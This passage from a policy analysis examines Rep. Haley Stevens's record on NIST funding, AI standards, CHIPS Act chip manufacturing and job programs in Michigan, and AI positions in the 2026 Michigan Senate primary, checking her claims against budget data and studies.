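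Support for the foundation is unusually broad. House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024) lists four former NIST directors, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and several AI safety groups as supporters. One of those groups, the Center for AI Policy, cautioned that the foundation's board would have to prevent conflicts of interest and that private money should supplement public funding, not replace it. A conflict could arise, for example, if an AI company donated to the foundation while NIST was testing its models. Even a well-run foundation would be a poor substitute for appropriations, because donors choose what to support and can stop giving.

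Stevens has also backed the narrower Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, which would have NIST produce guidance and training materials for small companies that want to use AI. The Science Committee approved it in September 2024, but Congress did not pass it before that term ended. It was not among the June 2026 bills.

### The cuts Stevens warned about

On January 14, 2026, the subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about the AI Action Plan. Stevens (2026), in *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on AI Action Plan*, argued that the administration was undermining NIST even though its own plan relied on the agency. She said the president's fiscal 2026 budget "slashes NIST's funding by $325 million" and eliminates more than 500 laboratory jobs, which would hinder NIST's work on AI and weaken cybersecurity and privacy standards.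 She also objected to the administration's attempts to end MEP and its cancellation of a chip institute.

Her budget figure was right. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion*, a 2025 presentation, put the agency's funding at $1,157 million that year and the 2026 request at $832 million. In its formal request, NIST (2025) described a larger decrease of about $628 million from 2024, but local projects requested by members of Congress had inflated the 2024 total.

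The laboratories would have lost $150 million, or 17 percent of their budget, which was less than half of the $325 million cut. Most of the rest would have come from manufacturing programs. A cut of that size could still have hurt the AI work. Doubleday's *Lawmakers boost funding for NIST after proposed cuts* reported that the White House wanted to reduce both money and positions in areas such as cybersecurity and privacy. But Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) found no apparent mention of the AI Safety Institute in the proposal, so the effect on AI in particular is uncertain.

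Cutting 500 jobs would not necessarily have meant 500 more people leaving NIST, because a budget can eliminate vacant posts. The agency had already lost about 420 employees by the time of its 2025 presentation.

The administration justified the cuts by saying NIST had funded awards for developing curricula "that advance a radical climate agenda", according to MeriTalk. That reason had little to do with AI. NIST does work on climate, and the 2022 Act requires a center for measuring greenhouse gases. But the administration's reason doesn't explain the cuts to cybersecurity, and it is a weak reason for cutting the manufacturing programs, which Manufacturing Dive identified as major targets.

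When Stevens spoke, House and Senate negotiators had already agreed to reject most of the cut, which she did not mention. The final law gave NIST $1.8 billion. This looks like a large increase, but APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) explains that $662 million of it was for outside construction and community projects, which Congress often places in NIST's budget. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that the laboratories received $843.9 million. That was $137 million more than the request, but $13 million less than in 2025 and 70 percent of the amount in the Act.

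For 2027 the administration has proposed $853 million for NIST as a whole, a 28 percent cut once the outside projects are excluded. The laboratories would get $729 million. House appropriators proposed slightly less for them, about $725 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Either figure is about 57 percent of the $1,283 million the Act authorized for laboratories that year. Stevens's warning is therefore more relevant to 2027 than to 2026, because this time the House has also proposed cutting the laboratories.

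### Voluntary standards or binding rules

NIST's AI standards are voluntary for developers unless a contract or another law requires compliance. Stevens's NIST bills, the NIST for the Future Act and the EPIC Act, would not change that or impose safety requirements on AI companies, and she did not ask for any in her January 2026 statement. She hasn't made binding rules part of her work on NIST, though she may favor them elsewhere.

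There are good reasons to keep NIST's standards voluntary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) supported Stevens's bill because it valued standards that industry leads and agrees on. Companies know their systems well and may share more with an agency that can't punish them. NIST can also revise guidance faster than Congress can amend a law, which matters in AI because tests go out of date quickly. If the law required companies to pass a bad test, they could focus on the test instead of the danger.

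The main weakness is that the companies most willing to follow a standard may be the ones that least need it. A careful developer may lose time and money to a rival that skips the same checks, and most of the harm from an unsafe system may fall on people who never chose to use it. According to the Science Committee's own report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2020 that none of the agencies it surveyed had implemented NIST's cybersecurity guidance on protecting their supply chains. This makes it hard to assume that competing companies will follow NIST's advice.

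Binding rules could require every developer to test its systems, disclose the results and fix serious problems, but they could also burden small companies or lock in poor measurements. Congress has been considering several versions. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and a plan by the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee to address "catastrophic" AI risks. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would combine safety provisions for advanced models with a three-year block on many state AI laws. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*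 (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development, though not necessarily soon.

A legislator can support both NIST and regulation. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has also sponsored the Senate bill on CAISI and voluntary standards. A law requiring AI systems to be secure would need a definition of "secure" and a reliable test for it, and NIST does this kind of work. Voluntary standards are probably not enough for the most serious risks, but binding rules would be difficult to write or enforce well without NIST's laboratories, which Congress has been underfunding.

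## The case from federal research to Michigan manufacturing

Stevens argues that the United States let chip production and research funding decline, and that this hurt Michigan's carmakers and suppliers when chips ran short in 2021. She says federal money can restore production, train workers and spread new technology, bringing jobs to Michigan and helping the country compete. The evidence for the decline and the shortage is good, but the evidence that the money brings jobs to Michigan is much weaker.

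### Fewer chips, fewer cars

In 2022 Stevens told Athey that the country had made 40 percent of the world's chips in the 1990s and now made 12 or 13 percent. Such figures usually come from a 2020 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, and Boston Consulting Group. The study put the US share of world manufacturing capacity at 37 percent in 1990 and 12 percent in 2020. Stevens rounded the first number up, but the US share did fall by about two-thirds.

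The study counted factories on American soil, whoever owned them. American companies still accounted for nearly half of the world's chip sales in 2020, often using factories in Asia. US capacity grew over those thirty years, but Taiwan, South Korea and China added capacity much faster, often with government help. Federal research and development spending has also fallen relative to the economy, from about 1.9 percent in the mid-1960s, during the race to the Moon, to about 0.7 percent in 2020.

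Rep. Haley Stevens's office cited an estimate by the research firm IHS Markit that the chip shortage kept 1.5 million cars from being built in 2021. The figure probably covers only American or North American plants, since the firm's worldwide estimate was about 9.5 million. It is plausible because US factories built roughly 10.9 million vehicles in 2019 and 9.2 million in 2021, though the pandemic also caused some of that drop.

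The chip shortage hurt some companies more than others. General Motors reported a record adjusted profit for 2021 because scarce cars sold at higher prices. A small company that makes brackets for those cars earns money only on the brackets it ships, so Stevens had good reason to talk about suppliers as well as the big carmakers.

It is less clear that more American chip factories would have prevented the shortage. Carmakers cut their chip orders when the pandemic began. By the time car sales recovered, chipmakers had promised much of their capacity to laptop and phone makers. Then a winter storm shut several chip plants in Texas, and a fire damaged an important one in Japan. Domestic factories protect the chip supply well against a war or an export ban, but they don't help much when carmakers misjudge demand or a local disaster shuts a plant.

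### Old chips for cars, new chips for AI

Most chips in a car do simple jobs, such as moving a window or timing the fuel injection. Chipmakers can build them with processes that are ten or twenty years old. A carmaker may use the same part for a decade, and has to test it against heat, cold and vibration before putting it in a car. Redesigning the part for a newer process would cost a lot and often gain little. Driver-assistance systems are the main exception, since they need more computing power.

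Training and running large AI models takes an enormous number of calculations, so AI chips are made with the most advanced processes, which fit more transistors into the same area and reduce the electricity used per calculation. Very few companies can make these chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them. A factory built for window controllers can't simply switch to AI chips, and using an advanced factory for window controllers would waste expensive equipment.

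Advanced and older chips both qualified for the Act's $39 billion for plants, but Congress reserved only $2 billion of it for older types. The Biden administration's largest awards went to Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron, which together won more than $25 billion, mostly for advanced processors and memory. Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries, which supply many car chips, together won about $3 billion.

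Stevens's office correctly listed "support for the auto-grade chips" among the Act's benefits, but that support was a small part of the spending. The 2021 car shortage made a good case for it, but the case for advanced chips is that the United States relies on Taiwan for them, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. By January 2026, Stevens was praising NIST's role in bringing back chip manufacturing for "the next generation of AI chips", though making those chips would do little to prevent another shortage like the one in 2021.

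### What Michigan received

In an April 2023 floor speech, Stevens credited the Act with new chip factories, citing Ohio and Arizona before adding, "We have Hemlock in Michigan." The speech opened with a tribute to a local judge, so it appears in the Congressional Record as *Honoring the 44th District Court Judge Jamie Wittenberg* (2023).

Hemlock Semiconductor makes extremely pure silicon, which other companies turn into the wafers on which chips are built. In October 2024 the Commerce Department announced a preliminary agreement to give the company up to $325 million for a new plant in Hemlock, Michigan. The department expected the plant to create about 180 permanent manufacturing jobs and more than 1,000 construction jobs. The full award would come to roughly $1.8 million per permanent job, so it makes more sense as a way to secure a scarce material than as a jobs program.

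Michigan also lost a far larger project. In July 2025 Governor Gretchen Whitmer announced that a company news outlets identified as SanDisk had dropped plans for a chip plant near Flint. The state had hoped for an investment of about $63 billion and thousands of jobs. Whitmer blamed national economic uncertainty. The company had not won a grant under the Act, but it could have claimed the Act's tax credit, which Congress had raised from 25 to 35 percent earlier that month.

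In January 2026 Stevens protested another loss, saying the administration had "arbitrarily cancelled" SMART USA, the Manufacturing USA institute for semiconductors, in December. The Biden administration had chosen an operator for the North Carolina institute in November 2024 and planned to provide $285 million. The institute's researchers were to develop digital twins, computer models of a factory or chip that let engineers test a change before making it with real equipment.

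Stevens said the cancellation stalled "years of progress", which is an exaggeration because the institute was barely a year old, though planning had started earlier. The cancellation may have mattered more because it showed that a project could lose its funding even after Congress had appropriated the money. The institute was funded from the chip half of the Act, which had its appropriations in place, unlike most of the money for NSF. Michigan companies could have used the institute's research, but they would have benefited only indirectly.

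### How MEP works and counts jobs

MEP is the most direct link between a federal science agency and Michigan's small manufacturers. If a machine shop with forty workers wants to buy a robot but has no engineer to choose one, the state's MEP center can send someone to study the work, recommend equipment and train the staff, usually for a fee. NIST's *MEP Economic Impacts Boost Business and Jobs* (2025) lists automation and AI among the technologies the centers help companies adopt. The network has nearly 1,400 experts and a center in every state.

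Much of this is business advice with little connection to new research. In NIST's summary for fiscal 2023, clients' main concerns included cutting costs (64 percent) and recruiting employees (60 percent), compared with 38 percent for product development. Good advice can still save a company, but MEP's results are weak evidence for the value of laboratory research.

The Act set a 2023 target of $372 million for manufacturing programs, about three-quarters of it for MEP, but actual spending on MEP was far lower. NIST calculated that MEP created or retained one job for every $1,633 of federal money in fiscal 2023. The 107,100 jobs counted that year imply federal spending of about $175 million.

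That is a very low price for a manufacturing job. The figure leaves out what clients and states pay, but the main reason to doubt it is how MEP counts jobs. Stevens told the January 2026 hearing that Michigan's center "created or saved 5,000 Michigan jobs" in 2024. Such numbers come from a survey by an outside firm, Fors Marsh, which contacts clients six months after a project ends, according to NIST's *MEP Supporting Statement* (2024). The survey asks companies how NIST's centers affected their sales, jobs, investment and costs over the past year. Nearly 75 percent of clients responded in fiscal 2024, a good rate, but the answers are still the clients' own estimates.

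Most of the jobs in the national total are retained jobs, which are harder to count than new hires because a company has to guess how many people it would have laid off without the center's help. The Upjohn Institute, an employment research center in Michigan, reported that clients credited MEP with 100,721 jobs in fiscal 2017, of which 76,511 were retained and 24,210 were new. If Michigan's 5,000 jobs had the same mix, about 1,200 would have been new.

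NIST's fact sheet on the Michigan center has an example of how generous the estimates can be. The center helped train three of the 25 employees at L'Anse Manufacturing, a machining company in the Upper Peninsula, in project management. The company reported 24 new or retained jobs and $150,000 in new or retained sales, or $6,250 per job. The training may well have been useful, but it is hard to believe that nearly every job at the company depended on it.

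The Michigan total also varies a lot from year to year. The same survey credited the center with 10,651 jobs in 2018, according to DBusiness' *Survey*, and NIST's fact sheet gives 6,880 for fiscal 2023. Stevens's figure for 2024 is less than half of the 2018 total. One large client can change the total, so the drop doesn't prove that the center got worse, and a single year's count is a poor measure of its work.

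Some evaluations compare MEP's clients with similar companies that didn't use it. In a 1999 study, the economist Ron Jarmin found that productivity grew between 3 and 16 percent more at client plants than at other plants from 1987 to 1992. Clifford Lipscomb and colleagues found in 2018 that clients were more likely to stay in business, and that the smallest ones had faster productivity growth. Companies that ask for help may already be better managed, and these studies could not fully rule that out. Still, they are better evidence for MEP than the job counts, and Stevens would have a stronger case if she cited them.

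The Trump administration has tried to end federal support for MEP. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told ten state centers that it would not renew their funding, but then paid them through the end of the fiscal year. Michigan's center was not among them. HigherGov, a website that tracks federal awards, lists a newer agreement for the Michigan center's operator, apparently from 2025. The administration also proposed no money for MEP in 2026, but Congress kept the program.

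MEP is still at risk. The administration's 2027 request leaves $124 million for everything NIST does outside its laboratories, including buildings, which is less than MEP alone spent in 2023.

### From problems at home to a race with China

Stevens has changed how she explains the purpose of federal research. In the spring of 2021 she said that foreign competitors "do not motivate" the work on NSF. A year later, as a conferee, she told Athey that the bill was "overall a competitiveness agenda". Part of the difference is that in 2021 she was discussing which problems NSF should study, while the 2022 package included chip factories, which countries were openly competing to attract.

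But by 2023 she was also describing NSF as a way to compete with China. She had joined the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and in her April floor speech she talked about a race with China over supercomputers and quantum technology. "We want to have these technologies here," she said, and gave this as the reason Congress had created NSF's TIP directorate. Two years earlier she had presented it mainly as a way to solve American social and economic problems.

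The speech is her fullest defense of industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries. She said the country had become "laissez-faire" about manufacturing and called the Act a "catch-up bill". She wanted the government to invest alongside companies, as it had in the Chicago institute where she once worked, rather than copy China's "top down" system. She also argued that tariffs could not be a comprehensive industrial policy. She proposed a supply chain office in the Commerce Department that would run simulations to find weak points before the next emergency.

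Stevens overstated the 1985 trade deficit with China by a factor of a thousand. She said it had grown from $6 billion that year to $83 billion in 2000, but Census Bureau data put the 1985 deficit in goods at $6 million. The error understated the deficit's growth, so it didn't help her argument.

By 2026 Stevens had extended this case to AI. She told the January hearing that nobody could discuss AI and American competitiveness without discussing Michigan manufacturing. In a May debate, she said the country had to compete with China and would "win the future" from Michigan (Solis, 2026, *Democratic U.S. Senate candidates spar over AI data centers, AIPAC funding*). AI could help a small factory find defects or schedule its machines, but it could also let the factory do the same work with fewer people. Stevens says she wants both productivity and jobs, but she hasn't explained in much detail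 what she would do when they conflict.

### Would the factories have come anyway?

In the 2023 speech, Stevens said the Act's $52 billion had already "begat" $200 billion of private investment. The Commerce Department had not yet awarded any of the money for chip plants. Companies had announced projects partly because they expected grants and tax credits, but some plans were older than the Act. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, and Intel its Ohio project in January 2022. The Act probably made both projects larger or more secure, but it did not cause all of the investment.

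A common objection to industrial policy is that a subsidy may go to a company that would have built its factory in the same place anyway, in which case it benefits only the company's shareholders. Timothy Bartik, an Upjohn economist, reviewed studies of state and local incentives in 2018 and concluded that typical ones change between 2 and 25 percent of companies' decisions. The chip subsidies have probably changed a larger share, because they are much larger than typical incentives and building in Asia is much cheaper.

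Many economists also worry that officials will choose badly or favor companies with good lobbyists. Governments can outbid one another for the same factory, and protected companies have less reason to cut costs. The supply of skilled workers is also limited, so a subsidized chip plant may hire engineers away from other manufacturers instead of increasing the total number employed.

Supporters reply that chip buyers don't pay to keep the whole supply chain safe. A phone company may save money by using one factory in Taiwan, but the economy suffers if a war closes it. Other governments already subsidize their chipmakers, so the country with the lowest price isn't always the best place to build. These are good reasons to pay for some domestic production even if it costs more, but they don't show how much to pay or that Michigan should get a large share.

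The economic case for research is stronger than the case for factories. Companies spend too little on basic research because competitors can use many of the results without paying for them. Because the results spread, it is also hard to promise the benefits to one state. A discovery made in Ann Arbor can create jobs in Texas or Taiwan. Michigan is well placed to use research on cars and manufacturing because it has so many engineers and suppliers, though the benefit to the state is a reasonable hope rather than a measured result.

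### AI in the 2026 Senate primary

Stevens and Abdul El-Sayed both cited public investment in arguing for their AI policies. Stevens wanted more of it so that Michigan could share in the growth. El-Sayed argued that the public had already paid for the research behind the internet, without which AI would not exist, and should therefore own part of the AI companies.

In *First, Do No Harm* (2026), Abdul El-Sayed's U.S. Senate campaign backed Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to put half of the stock of the largest AI companies into public hands and pay Americans an annual dividend. El-Sayed also wanted public appointees or elected members to hold a majority of board seats at companies developing the most advanced AI. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to give up controlling interests in such companies. A tax on automation would help pay for free education, longer unemployment benefits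 and wage insurance for workers who had to take lower-paid jobs.

Public ownership would spread the profits, but it could also weaken oversight, because a government that earns money from AI companies has a reason to regulate them lightly. El-Sayed saw part of this problem when he told Bridge Michigan that owning half the stock "doesn't help you" if nobody enforces safety requirements. He wanted the companies supervised much as banks are.

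Stevens's proposals were much less specific. In *Michigan's US Senate candidates weigh in on data centers and AI* (The 'Gander, December 2025), she called for a "clear, responsible policy framework" that would support productivity and workers and protect taxpayers from higher costs. She cited her AI legislation and the CHIPS and Science Act as evidence of her experience. *Mallory McMorrow releases plan for Michigan data centers done right* (The 'Gander, March 2026) reported that Stevens had not released an AI plan, unlike McMorrow, a state senator then also in the race. NOTUS found that she had mostly avoided AI on the campaign trail while advancing bills in the House to promote its use.

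She did accept that AI companies should share their gains, telling Bridge Michigan in June that they needed "real skin in the game" in supporting the tax base. That suggests taxes rather than public ownership, but she named no new tax or rate. Like El-Sayed, she aimed to prevent job losses, but she offered nothing as concrete as his wage insurance.

The two were closer on AI data centers. Both wanted union jobs and no increase in household electricity bills. In a July debate, Stevens said she would "force these data centers to pay their utility bills" and keep Michigan at the forefront of innovation (Cama, 2026, *Michigan Senate primary puts data center politics to the test*). El-Sayed wanted binding agreements with local communities, money held in escrow, and power for officials to shut down centers that broke the terms. He did not support the national moratorium Sanders wanted.

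El-Sayed's narrow win in August doesn't show which of these approaches voters preferred. Bridge Michigan (2026) found that money in politics dominated the race, and the candidates also disagreed about health care, immigration and Israel.
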